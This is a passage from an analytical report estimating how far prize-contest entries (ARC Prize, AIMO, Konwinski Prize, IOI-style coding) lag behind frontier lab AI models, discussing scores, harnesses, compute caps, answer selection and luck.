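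Some of that drop comes from luck, since repeated submission inflates live scores. When Nguyen and Trinh reran NVARC's released model unchanged, its scores had a standard deviation of about two points. The private tasks may also be slightly harder. In either case, comparing a private score with a lab's semi-private one makes the entry look a few points worse than it was. The lag for 2025 is the same with either score, because Gemini 3 Pro was the first unmodified model above 24.03% and also the first above 27.64%.

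Giotto.ai led that list of high scores with 27.08% but is not among the five prize winners. It may have done badly on the private tasks or declined to publish its system, as MindsAI did the year before.

### 2026: four months behind on ARC-AGI-2

Faisal counts 8,466 teams in the 2026 contest across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 tracks, up from 1,455 the year before. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%. Tufa Labs came second, and four teams passed the 85% target that nobody had reached in the two earlier contests.

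The winning score rose by 67 points in a year, although systems had the same computer and the same twelve hours to answer as in 2025. Better open-weight models, better methods and more preparation before submission could all have contributed. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation for the year's overall progress, but does not name the model behind Chen's system.

ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated table of model scores, lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 on 9 July 2026. That was 116 days before entries closed on 2 November and 148 days before the prize results on 4 December. GPT-5.6's score is the first above 91.25% in the table, which begins on 9 June with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2%.

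Probably no unmodified model passed 91.25% earlier. The nearest candidate is Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slow and expensive mode of Google's model, which scored 84.6% in February 2026. Systems built around lab models may have passed 91.25% sooner. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in late March, The Decoder called both older tests "effectively saturated", largely because of software built around the models. If one of those systems had passed 91.25% on the hidden tasks by then, the lag would be more than seven months.

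The 116-day lag also depends on small differences between high scores. With 120 tasks and a true success rate of about 91%, chance gives a standard error of 2.6 points. Claude Fable 5 scored two points below Chen's system. If that counts as a tie, the first lab model reached this level on 9 June and the lag becomes 146 days. But Chen's system may have reached its final level before the deadline, which would shorten the lag. Four to five months is a reasonable range for the lag behind unmodified lab models.

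In 2026 the contest teams were further behind the labs in time than in either earlier year, but the gap in scores shrank, as often happens near the top of a scale. The best lab model at the 2026 deadline, GPT-6, scored 95.0%, less than four points above Chen. At the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 was almost 14 points above NVARC, and Poetiq was 30 points above it. The scores alone would therefore give the false impression that the contest teams had almost caught up in 2026.

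Chen's entry was much closer to the frontier than the open-weight models were. The highest-scoring unmodified open-weight model in ARC Prize's table is Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, at 81.7%, but it came out on 5 November, three days after the deadline. The best one available to contestants, a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model of 17 October, scored 78.1%. Chen's entry scored 13 points higher than that, using about $50 of computing per run. The much larger Kimi K3 scored only 60.4%.

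The difference is just as large when measured in time. Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 81.7% in February, almost nine months before the open-weight models reached that level. Chen reached a higher level about four months after a lab model did. A prize score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore a poor estimate of how far behind open-weight models are in general, because so much of the score comes from what the team did with the model.

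### What other teams got from the same computer

Nguyen and Trinh's account of their 2026 entry gives an idea of how much a score depends on the base model and how much on the work around it. They made 189 test runs on the contest computer with three open-weight models and documented how much each change affected the score. Their best score was 56.67%, well short of Chen's.

The starting point was NVARC's released model, which averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks, together with better use of the four GPUs, raised the average to 33.06%. Other versions drew on a collection of 95,993 artificial tasks, built from 12,000 distinct rules and checked to ensure that the examples pinned down the right rule. None did better than the version trained on real tasks alone. NVARC had relied heavily on synthetic puzzles the year before, so either the first few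 million examples had already given the model most of the benefit, or the new puzzles were too unlike the hidden ones. The new grids were about twice the size of typical ARC-AGI-2 grids and always contained six colours.

Their second model was Qwen3.8-27B, which came out in August 2026 and reasons at length before it answers. The main difficulty was time. The contest computer could generate about 490 tokens (word fragments) per second, or 21 million in twelve hours. The two hidden sets contain about 340 grids to solve, which leaves about 62,000 tokens for each, enough for one long attempt but not a second of the same length.

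The first contest score with this model was 26.81%, although ARC Prize had measured the same model at 42.4% with no time limit, at a cost of $0.45 per task. Nguyen and Trinh then set a fixed limit on the length of the model's thinking, had it complete a long first attempt at every grid before starting any second attempt, and had it write a Python program after each answer to check the rule against the worked examples. They also fine-tuned the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions. The score rose to 44.03%, and most of the gain came from how they ran the model. The time limit had lowered the score by about 15 points, and the team recovered all of them without a stronger model.

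Their best result came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, or experts, and only a few of them process any given token. The model has 125 billion parameters but uses just 6 billion at a time, so it is fast for its size. However, all 125 billion have to be held in the GPUs' memory, which left too little room to work on many puzzles at once. Nguyen and Trinh removed the experts that contributed least on relevant material, cutting each layer from 512 experts to 384 and then to 296. This and a more compact memory format increased the working memory from 0.55 million tokens to 1.96 million.

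One team's results on one computer ranged from 33% to 57%, depending mostly on the base model. Very different kinds of entries also beat NVARC's 2025 score of 27.64% on the live standings. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69%. Case and Danger scored 31.53% by adding a program with no neural network to NVARC's solution. On its own, that program scored 13.33% on the public tasks, at $0.000035 per task. Chen was still more than 30 points ahead of all of them, and three other teams scored above 85%, so access to the same hardware and open-weight models explains only part of a winning score.

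### ARC-AGI-3: two months late or a week early

ARC-AGI-3 scores a player by comparing the number of actions it takes on each level with the number people needed when they first saw the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

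Lab models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to almost 100% in less than six months. The best verified score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.51%. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.95% on 2 September.

Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%. Its entry The Duck won the first milestone prize at the end of June. ARC Prize describes it as a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that played by writing and running Python code. It could view each game as a picture and as a grid of characters, and it dropped its oldest messages when it ran out of room so it could keep playing indefinitely. Tufa Labs said hand-made tools had hurt the model, and that its gains came from giving it image input and from better base models.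 The second and third teams both used Google's Gemma-4-31B and had the model choose its actions directly.

The June system was still very weak. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a rival entry, Sarbloh, that scored 16.53% on the contest's hidden games with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. With the same model and GPU, The Duck scored 13.7 times lower, or about 1.2%. Tufa's final score was about sixty times that. A newer base model cannot fully explain the gain, since The Duck also used the newer model in this comparison. Faisal does not give the base model of Tufa's final system either.

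ARC Prize tests lab models on these games with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the company's own way of running the model, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with the adapter.

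Tufa's 72.56% falls between GPT-6 Astra's two scores. With the adapter, a lab model passed that level on 2 September, 61 days before the deadline. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored below it, as did its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on 17 November. The first lab model known to pass it with the standard harness was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 81.2% on 9 November, seven days after entries closed. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.37% on 29 September, presumably with the adapter. If it also passed 72.56% with the standard harness, the lag on that harness would be 34 days instead of minus seven.

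Two months is the better estimate of the lag in capability, because contest teams write their own harnesses and can store whatever they like between moves. The Duck, for example, had its own way of managing a long history. The standard harness is useful for comparing lab models with each other, but it doesn't give them a comparable way to store information between moves.

By the same reasoning, the adapter may still understate what the labs' models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6's gains in July from keeping its reasoning and condensing its history. Zeng and colleagues went further that summer with Schema, a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests it against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. Schema scored 99% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable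 5. If it had done nearly as well on the hidden games, it would have passed Tufa's score about a month before GPT-6 Astra did, and the lag would be close to three months.

Scores on the public games are a weak guide to scores on hidden ones, though. GPT-5.6 scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private set. The maker of the third-placed June entry also found that public results did not predict the contest score. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes an agent trained on all 25 public games. It cleared the first level in 40% of runs on public games held out of its training, under a move limit similar to the contest's, but scored 0.20% on the contest's live standings.

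Unmodified open-weight models scored far below Tufa's entry. The best in ARC Prize's table is the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 5.81%, followed by its September version with 3.26% and Inkling 2 Small with 2.55%. Tufa scored more than twelve times as much as the better DeepSeek version, on a single GPU. The contest allows about nine hours for 110 hidden games, or roughly five minutes per game. Part of the difference probably comes from the harness, since lab models also gained 30 points or more from a better one. The best open-weight model available in October 2026, run without extra software, was at about the level GPT-5.6 had reached in July. The contest winner scored higher than anything the labs had shown before September.

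## How far behind lab systems were the AI Mathematical Olympiad entries?

In March 2025, OpenAI's o3-preview solved between 43 and 47 of 50 hidden AIMO problems, depending on how much computing it used. The best entries that met the contest rules solved 34 of the same 50. This is the only direct comparison AIMO has produced. The entries did worse relative to lab models than those in that year's ARC puzzle contest, where the winner was ahead of every unmodified lab model when the contest closed.

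### Three contests at three levels of difficulty

| Contest | Level of the problems | Top score out of 50 | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMO1, 2024 | Intermediate high-school competitions | 29 | Numina's fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model |
| AIMO2, 2025 | National olympiads | 34 | NemoSkills' fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model |
| AIMO3, 2026 | National olympiads to the IMO | 46, on the leaderboard | Most leading entries used gpt-oss-120b |

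Numina won the first contest and $131,072, competing against 1,160 other teams, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). The team trained its model first on written solutions, then on solutions that mix reasoning with short Python programs. During the contest, the system made 48 attempts at each problem and submitted the most common answer.

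NemoSkills, the NVIDIA team that won the second contest, also used voting and Python but trained on far more material. It collected 3.2 million long solutions to its 540,000 problems from two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. It also developed GenSelect, in which a model compares several candidate solutions and picks the best.

The scores of 29, 34 and 46 are not directly comparable, because the organisers made the problems harder each time. *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (Rute, 2024) quotes their announcement that the second contest would move up to national olympiad level, with "AI hard" problems meant to defeat brute-force calculation and guesswork. The third contest moved up to IMO level and widened the range of possible answers from 1,000 numbers to 100,000. Numina's system would almost certainly have scored below 29 on the later problems, so the entries improved by more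 than the 17-point rise suggests. Better contest hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

The 46 needs more caution than the other two scores because it is the top leaderboard score that Nitarach recorded in April 2026, and the final ranking used different, private problems. The winning score on those problems was probably between 41.5 and 46.5. Nakago (2026), in *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, reports that nobody reached the 47 points needed for the largest prize. Yoshihara (2026), in *SOTAのさらに先へ* ("Beyond the State of the Art"), explains that the organisers ran each submission twice and averaged the two scores, so the highest possible score below 47 was 46.5. Yoshihara and Nakago's own team, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, scored 41.5. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an event page from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, calls that team "highly-ranked".

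Luck could account for much of the gap between those two figures. Nitarach's system averaged 39.3 with a standard deviation of 1.7, so it would reach 46 about once in 25,000 runs if its scores followed a normal curve. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of teams at more than 4,000. At that rate, six submissions from each team would be enough to expect one such score. A normal curve is a rough guide at best to scores this far from the average, but a system could score 46 once while usually scoring well below it.

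Nakago describes how the contest rewarded luck. Problems arrived one at a time in random order, and a team had to decide how long to spend on each without knowing what came next. A system that gave up early on hard problems and relied on one of its first few attempts being right scored lower on average, but its scores varied more. The best public notebook, which other teams could copy, worked this way. Nakago estimates that if 200 teams submitted such a system, about four would reach a score of 45, and that a steadier system with a better average would have almost no chance of winning. The ranking changed a lot when the private scores came out.

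This kind of luck also makes the time lag look shorter than it is. If thousands of teams submit systems whose scores vary by chance, some entry will reach a given score earlier than a typical entry could.

### The experiment with o3-preview

AIMO and OpenAI compared o3-preview with two of the leading AIMO2 entries, NemoSkills and imagination-research, on 50 problems that had never been published. NemoSkills scored 33, one less than its winning contest score of 34, probably because the experiment used the problems behind the public leaderboard, while the prize depended on the private ones.

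| System and conditions | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| o3-preview, least computing | 43 |
| o3-preview, more computing | 46 |
| o3-preview, most computing | 47 |
| o3-preview, also counting its second-ranked answers | 50 |
| NemoSkills, under the contest's compute cap | 33 |
| imagination-research, under the contest's compute cap | 34 |
| NemoSkills, on eight H100 GPUs | 35 |
| imagination-research, on eight H100 GPUs | 35 |
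| All AIMO2 entrants combined | 47 |

The combined score of 47 equals o3-preview's best run, but no single team's system achieved it. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of the contest's roughly two thousand teams got it right. Getting 47 from these entries would require already knowing which team's answer to each problem was correct.

Some of the 47 may also be lucky guesses. Answers in AIMO2 were whole numbers from 0 to 999. If 2,000 teams each guessed at random on a problem none could solve, there would be an 86% chance that at least one guess was right. Real wrong answers tend to cluster around the same few mistakes, so luck probably added less than this calculation implies.

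o3-preview's 50 has a similar weakness, since it gives credit for a second answer that the contest would not have accepted. The fair comparison is between single systems giving one answer per problem, and there the lab system solved 43 to 47 and the entries 33 to 35.

Allowing for computing on both sides narrows the gap from 13 problems to eight, so most of it remains. At its most expensive, o3-preview solved 13 more problems than the better entry did under the contest's cap. At its cheapest, it solved eight more than either entry did on eight H100s. These results support a weaker claim than the organisers' argument that the gap nearly closes once cost is taken into account.

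o3-preview's eight-problem lead on 50 problems could be partly luck, but it is unlikely to be all luck. If o3-preview and the entry were equally good, o3-preview would lead by at least eight between 0.4% and 7% of the time. The exact chance depends on how many problems the entry solved that o3-preview missed, which is at most seven because o3-preview missed seven problems at its cheapest setting.

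The organisers could still be right if o3-preview's cheapest run cost much more than an entry's run on eight H100s, because a comparison at equal cost would then narrow the gap between them. However, extra computing power made little difference to the entries. Eight H100s have almost seven times the contest machine's memory and are much faster, but with them NemoSkills solved only two more problems and imagination-research one more.

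The cap may have lowered AIMO2 entrants' scores by more than this difference of one or two problems, because both teams had chosen and trained their models to fit the small machine. Running the same model on a larger machine gives it more time and more attempts, but a team that had expected eight H100s could have started with a much bigger model.

The organisers announced the results in September 2025 and, in the headline, described the gap between commercial and open-source models as "shrinking". The experiment measured the gap only once, so it cannot alone show that the gap was shrinking.

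### AIMO3 and OpenAI's open-weight model

Entrants in the third contest could start from a much stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. By 1 December the leaderboard showed a score of 38, according to the Lean forum thread *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*. Nitarach averaged 39.3 using gpt-oss-120b as downloaded.

Further training improved gpt-oss-120b only slightly. Yoshihara's team collected 22,287 solutions to difficult problems, written by other open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5, and trained the model on them for ten passes. After two passes and after five, it was worse than before training. After ten, its accuracy with eight votes on the team's own set of 285 problems had risen from 77.9% to 78.6%. A second version, which the team trained by rewarding correct answers, reached 78.8%, but it took longer to answer and had to run at less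 favourable settings to finish in time. The team therefore submitted the first version, which scored 43 on the public leaderboard and 41.5 on the private one.

Nakago reports that models of about 20 billion parameters were easy to improve, while those above 100 billion were very difficult to improve with the training data available to outside researchers. A team's choice of downloaded model therefore affected its score more in AIMO3 than in ARC Prize 2026.

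However, a footnote in Štefánik and colleagues' paper lists DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, among the three highest-ranked models in AIMO3. That would be remarkable, because Nitarach averaged only 31 with gpt-oss-20b, which is more than twice as large. Some of the paper's contributors help to organise AIMO and may be referring to rankings that the main leaderboard does not show. Even so, the footnote is a reason not to assume that every top entry used gpt-oss-120b.

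Because so many entries relied on this model, the time lag in AIMO3 partly reflects when OpenAI chose to release it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the US olympiad, with software tools allowed for every model. On the 2025 exam it scored 97.9%, compared with 98.4% for o3 and 99.5% for o4-mini, closed models that OpenAI had released in April 2025. By this measure, open-weight models nearly matched OpenAI's April models in less than four months.

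Scores this close to 100% cannot show small differences in ability, so gpt-oss-120b may have been weaker than o3 on harder problems. The four-month lag is also weak evidence of how long other developers would have needed to reach the same level. It would have been zero if OpenAI had published the weights in April. Had OpenAI never published them, AIMO3 teams would have used something else, and the best model Nitarach tried from any other company scored 23. That comparison is rough because Nitarach gave some of those models fewer attempts. This counts against the diffusion claim, since the capability spread largely because one leading lab released the weights.

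### Finding the right answer and choosing it

The contest's hosts also tested gpt-oss-120b with many attempts at each problem. Nitarach reports that it solved about 45.5 of the 50 private problems within 20 attempts (95% confidence interval 43 to 48) and about 49 within 100. Only one problem across the public and private sets remained unsolved.

These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt gives the right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

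1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model gets a hard problem right in 10% of its attempts, it has an 88% chance of finding the answer at least once in 20 attempts and will almost certainly find it in 100. But a contest system has to submit one answer. If the same model gives a particular wrong answer in 30% of its attempts, that answer will usually win the vote, and more attempts make this more likely. In Nakago's simulations, too, a large vote does worse than a single attempt when the correct answer is in the minority.

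Nitarach's best leaderboard score was 42, about three and a half points below the hosts' figure for 20 attempts, and the average of 39.3 was about six points below it. The two results come from different sets of 50 problems, so the differences are approximate. Nitarach calls the shortfall "selection loss", meaning the system produced the right answer but did not choose it.

Without an answer key, a program has difficulty checking its answer to an olympiad problem. Confirming that 4,217 is the right count of some geometric arrangement, for example, can take as much work as solving the problem, whereas checking a proposed factorisation of a large number takes one multiplication. Nakago therefore describes AIMO3 problems as "easy to guess, hard to verify".

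Some methods work better than voting, but they take time and memory. Sakana AI's team found that GenSelect could add about eight points, though the results varied widely. The team also tried giving the model several of its own solutions and asking for an improved one. It expected a 16.9% gain from this, but the combined solutions took up too much of the model's working memory. The team used neither method in its final entry.

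Even ordinary voting was difficult to fit into the five hours. The team's system would have needed 342 minutes for a 50-problem rehearsal. The team cut this to 253 minutes with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes the next few words and the large model checks them all at once. This doesn't change the large model's output. The compute cap therefore lowered AIMO3 scores partly by ruling out methods for choosing among answers the model had already found.

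gpt-oss-120b solved 49 problems at least once in 100 attempts, so it can sometimes solve nearly every problem in the contest. Lucky guessing contributes almost nothing to this figure, since 100 random guesses among 100,000 possible answers would include the correct one only 0.1% of the time. The figure is not comparable to o3-preview's 43 to 47, because the problems differ and o3-preview had to choose which answers to submit.

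### Open-weight models at the IMO itself

IMO contestants write proofs for six problems, and human graders mark each proof out of seven, for a maximum of 42 points. AI systems that take part have no compute cap like Kaggle's.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, the threshold for a gold medal. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, both systems solved the first five problems, and Google's score was up from 28 the year before. About four months later, in late November, DeepSeek released the open-weight model DeepSeekMath-V2 and reported that it had also solved five of the six 2025 problems. The problems and solutions had been public since July, and official IMO graders did not mark DeepSeek's proofs.

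An open-weight system earned an official gold score in July 2026. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry, which NVIDIA built from its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. It scored 30 points, one above that year's gold threshold. The project included members of the team that had won AIMO2, so the result shows what some of the same people could do without that contest's hardware limit.

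The system worked on each problem in rounds, using three versions of the model. In the first round, they wrote 384 proofs, following eight sets of instructions. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if it got full marks in all 16 judgments. If none passed, the system took up to 16 of the best proofs, added the judges' criticisms and had the models write 192 revisions, for up to eight rounds. It chose which proof to submit using a final set of 48 judgments per proof. The system ran without internet access or outside tools, and NVIDIA published the weights, code and training data.

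It would therefore have met most of AIMO's rules, but not the one on hardware. The model has 550 billion parameters, and the full run took 4,800 GPU-hours, or 800 per problem. AIMO3 allowed five GPU-hours for 50 problems, or 0.1 per problem. Nemotron used about 8,000 times that much GPU time per problem, on newer and faster chips.

After 1,464 GPU-hours, the system had found all six of the proofs it submitted, and the rest of the 4.5 hours brought no improvement. The four proofs that earned full marks were ready within 76 minutes of the start of each session. NVIDIA let the search continue after the deadline, and after more than eight hours it produced a better attempt at Problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave that attempt four points out of seven, which would have raised the total to 33.

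Choosing among proofs was also a weakness, as it had been in AIMO3. Nemotron earned only one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its own judges had estimated its total score at about 32, and a separate panel of AI models made the same mistake. More judges of the same sort would therefore probably not have helped.

Nemotron's score of 30 in 2026 is better compared with other AI scores on the same paper than with the labs' 35 in 2025. The threshold for gold fell by six points between the two years, which suggests that the 2026 paper was harder. *IMO 2026 results* (British Mathematical Olympiad, 2026) reports that one member of the British team won gold with 29 points by solving the same four problems as Nemotron. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, reports that RedNote, a Chinese social media company, achieved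 the first perfect score by an AI model. The best AI result was therefore 12 points higher than Nemotron's, out of a possible 42.

Some unofficial results make open-weight models look closer to the frontier. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a software company's blog post about the 2026 problems, ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem. Like AIMO2's combined 47, this counts the best attempt without testing whether the model could have picked it out. NVIDIA claimed gold-level performance on the 2025 IMO for Nemotron-Cascade-2, a small open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters. But in the hosts' AIMO3 tests, gpt-oss-120b beat Nemotron-Cascade-2 on both the public and private problems, however many attempts the two models had.

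Open-weight models are much further behind in research mathematics. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on problems from working mathematicians, gave five systems ten new problems in October 2026. The best, a set of tools called ProofCouncil running on an OpenAI model, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. A system built on the open-weight Kimi K3 solved none, at a cost of about $2,000. The thirty expert reviewers who graded the work judged the Kimi K3 system to be generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which puts the lag at that level at ten months or more. The test included only one open-weight system and ten problems, but bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference between zero and seven.

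### Which time lags can be calculated

The clearest measure of the lag comes from comparing when models solved five problems on the 2025 IMO paper. OpenAI and Google did so in July 2025 and DeepSeek did in November, which puts open-weight models about four months behind. That is close to Epoch AI's average lag across general benchmarks. The four-month figure applies only to large models run without a cap, and it relies on DeepSeek's own report of its score.

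Counting official gold medals instead gives a lag of 12 months, from July 2025 to July 2026. But the IMO takes place once a year, so official results can only show a lag in whole years. The official lag would have been 12 months whether an open-weight system first reached gold standard in September 2025 or in June 2026.

The AIMO2 experiment partly answers this question for contest-legal entries. OpenAI announced o3-preview on 20 December 2024, and AIMO2 closed at the start of April 2025. If the December version could already solve 34 of the problems, the entries reached that score at least three months after the leading labs. An earlier lab model may also have reached it, which would make the lag longer.

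The lag at 43 problems cannot be calculated yet. A lab system had reached that score by March 2025, but no published result shows when a contest-legal entry first did so. The organisers could find out by running an AIMO3 entry on the 50 problems from the o3-preview experiment, under the 2026 limits of one H100 and five hours. The best choice would be an entry that used gpt-oss-120b without further training, because the model's weights date from August 2025 and it cannot have been trained on problems that were still secret then.

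If such an entry solved 43 or more problems, the lag would be about nine months, measured from the experiment to the first AIMO3 entries in late 2025. The lag for the open-weight model itself would be about five months, measured to its release. If every AIMO3 entry solved fewer than 43, the lag at that score would be longer than the 13 months between the experiment and April 2026.

The reverse test would give a lag for AIMO3's own scores. Lab models with known release dates would each give one answer per problem on the 50 private AIMO3 problems, and the lag would be measured from the earliest-released model that matched the winner's score. If the organisers also ran the winning system many times and used its average score, the result would depend less on which team had the luckiest run.

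## Do coding contests show the same gap?

Coding contests do not show how many months entries that follow contest rules lag behind the leading labs. The Konwinski Prize tested offline open-weight systems on software bugs that they could not have trained on, but no lab model has a published score on the same bugs. Open-weight models reached gold-medal scores on problems from the two main programming olympiads two to three months after the labs did, but those runs had no compute cap, and at least one used far more attempts than a prize would allow.

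### The Konwinski Prize

The first round closed to entries in March 2025, and the final result came in July. Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won $50,000 with a score of 7.5%, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. That was the minimum prize for the top entry, guaranteed even if it scored below 90%, according to Semafor's report at the launch.

The score was low partly because the contest seems to have penalised wrong answers. CLIST, a website that collects contest standings, lists one entrant in 526th place with a score of −1. A system would get that score by submitting a wrong patch (a proposed change to the code) for every issue, if the contest gave 1 point for a correct patch, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a skipped issue, then averaged the points across all issues.

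Under such a rule, a patch with probability p of being correct changes the expected score by

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it is worth submitting only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Consider a system that can fix 20% of the issues but cannot tell which of its patches work. It scores −60% if it submits a patch for everything and zero if it submits nothing. To do better, it has to recognise its own correct patches, which was also a weakness of the AIMO3 entries. Few teams managed this. CLIST gives the score of the team in 13th place as 0.00, so at most 12 teams finished measurably above zero.

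Konwinski wrote in March 2025 that a next phase was in preparation, but the July result is still the only one widely reported. A single result can't show whether entries improved as teams got used to the format, as they did in the ARC Prize.

### Why 7.5% against 75% is not a lag

TechCrunch compared the result with a top score of 75% on SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench that the labs usually quoted. Digital Watch reported that "top AI models" had solved just 7.5% of the tasks, but the strongest lab models had not taken part, and the same article described the prize as a challenge for smaller models.

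In March 2024 the company Cognition reported that its coding agent Devin had solved 13.9% of a sample of the original SWE-bench. The K Prize closed a year later with a lower winning score. That would put the entries more than a year behind if the two tests were comparable, but they had little in common beyond their format.

| | Konwinski Prize, first round | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | New ones, collected after entries closed | 500 older ones from 12 Python repositories |
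| Effect of a wrong patch | Apparently loses a point | Scores zero |
| Hardware and time | Four L4 GPUs and about five minutes per issue | No common limit |
| Models | Open-weight, offline | Any |
| Could the model have trained on the solutions? | No | Yes |

The choice of issues could account for much of the difference. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that people checked the benchmark's 500 issues before including them. TechCrunch reported a top score of 34% on the full SWE-bench, which includes issues that did not pass this check. Different systems may have set the two records, but the drop from 75% to 34% suggests that a less carefully chosen set of bugs can more than halve a score, even with no change in who may enter or what hardware they use.

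Contamination also raises scores on the older test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* argues that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it was in a model's training data. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Konwinski told TechCrunch that it was unclear whether contamination or the difficulty of the new issues explained the low result.

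Open-weight models also scored far above 7.5% on the older test. Princeton RSE's *NeurIPS spotlight* describes SWE-smith, a method for making practice bugs by breaking working code so that its tests fail. Its developers made 50,000 such bugs from 128 repositories and used them to train an open model with 32 billion parameters, which solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each issue. The model came out shortly after the K Prize closed, so entrants could not have used it, but it is small enough to fit on the contest's four GPUs. If closed models scored 75% and an open one of this size 40%, the ban on closed models might explain only about half of the gap between 75% and 7.5%.

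The penalty alone could explain much of what remains. With one point deducted for each wrong patch, the 32-billion-parameter model's score would fall from 40.2% to −19.6% if it submitted a patch for every issue. A lab system that solved 75% would score 50%.

Closed models did better than open ones on SWE-bench Verified when Vals AI, a company that tests models, gave each one the same minimal harness, with a command line as its only tool. The difference was clearest on tasks that take between 15 minutes and an hour. But Vals AI did not apply a contest's compute cap, and the issues could have been in the models' training data.

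Separating these causes would require running a lab model on the K Prize issues under the same scoring rule. The model would have to predate the issues, because the bugs and their fixes are now public. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, would have qualified. A score near 7.5% would have shown that the new issues and the penalty were the cause, and a score of 40% or more would have pointed to the limits on models and hardware. This experiment becomes harder as the labs retire their old models. Large open-weight models from the same period, such as DeepSeek-R1, remain available and could at least show how much the hardware limit lowered the entrants' scores.

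### How much the olympiads' rules help

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the main programming contest for secondary-school students, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is its equivalent for university teams. In both, contestants write short programs to solve precisely stated problems, and a computer runs each program on hidden test cases. Labs and open-weight developers have attempted the same problems, so their scores are easier to compare than those from the K Prize and SWE-bench.

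IOI contestants get three problems on each of two five-hour days. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks, some of which require solving only small inputs or special cases. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) explains that contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and see their subtask results each time. They keep their best result on each subtask, even if different programs earned the points.

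These rules help a system that can produce many programs. Alarifi and Alam removed that help by allowing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 one submission and no feedback. Over 81 runs on each of three IOI problems, it averaged about 67, 31 and 25 out of 100, all below the average for human gold medallists. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI had announced a gold-level IOI score with earlier models. Three problems are a small sample, and GPT-5.5 ran at a medium reasoning setting, but the number of attempts strongly affects whether an AI system reaches gold.

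### Generate, cluster and select

The usual way to exploit the rules is to generate thousands of programs, group those that behave alike, and choose which to submit. DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked near the middle of the field in online contests with this approach in 2022. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI adapted it for the 2024 IOI. NVIDIA developed its own version, GenCluster, for open-weight models in 2025.

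First, the model writes many candidate programs. OpenAI's o1-ioi system wrote 10,000 for each subtask. Most candidates are wrong, and many of the others are versions of the same idea.

The model then writes more programs, some to generate random test inputs and others to check that the inputs obey the rules of the problem. The system runs every candidate on these inputs. It has no correct outputs to compare against, so it groups programs with identical outputs into clusters. If one member of a cluster fails when submitted, the others will probably fail too, so the system can save its remaining submissions for different ideas.

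GenCluster then ranks the clusters by tournament. The model compares programs from two clusters at a time and judges which is more likely to be correct, and the clusters with the most wins rank highest. Most AIMO entries took a vote instead, which picks the wrong answer when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

Finally, the system submits programs from the leading clusters in turn, starting with the hardest subtask. A program that solves that one often solves the easier ones too. When the contest's feedback shows that a subtask is complete, the system can move on to another.

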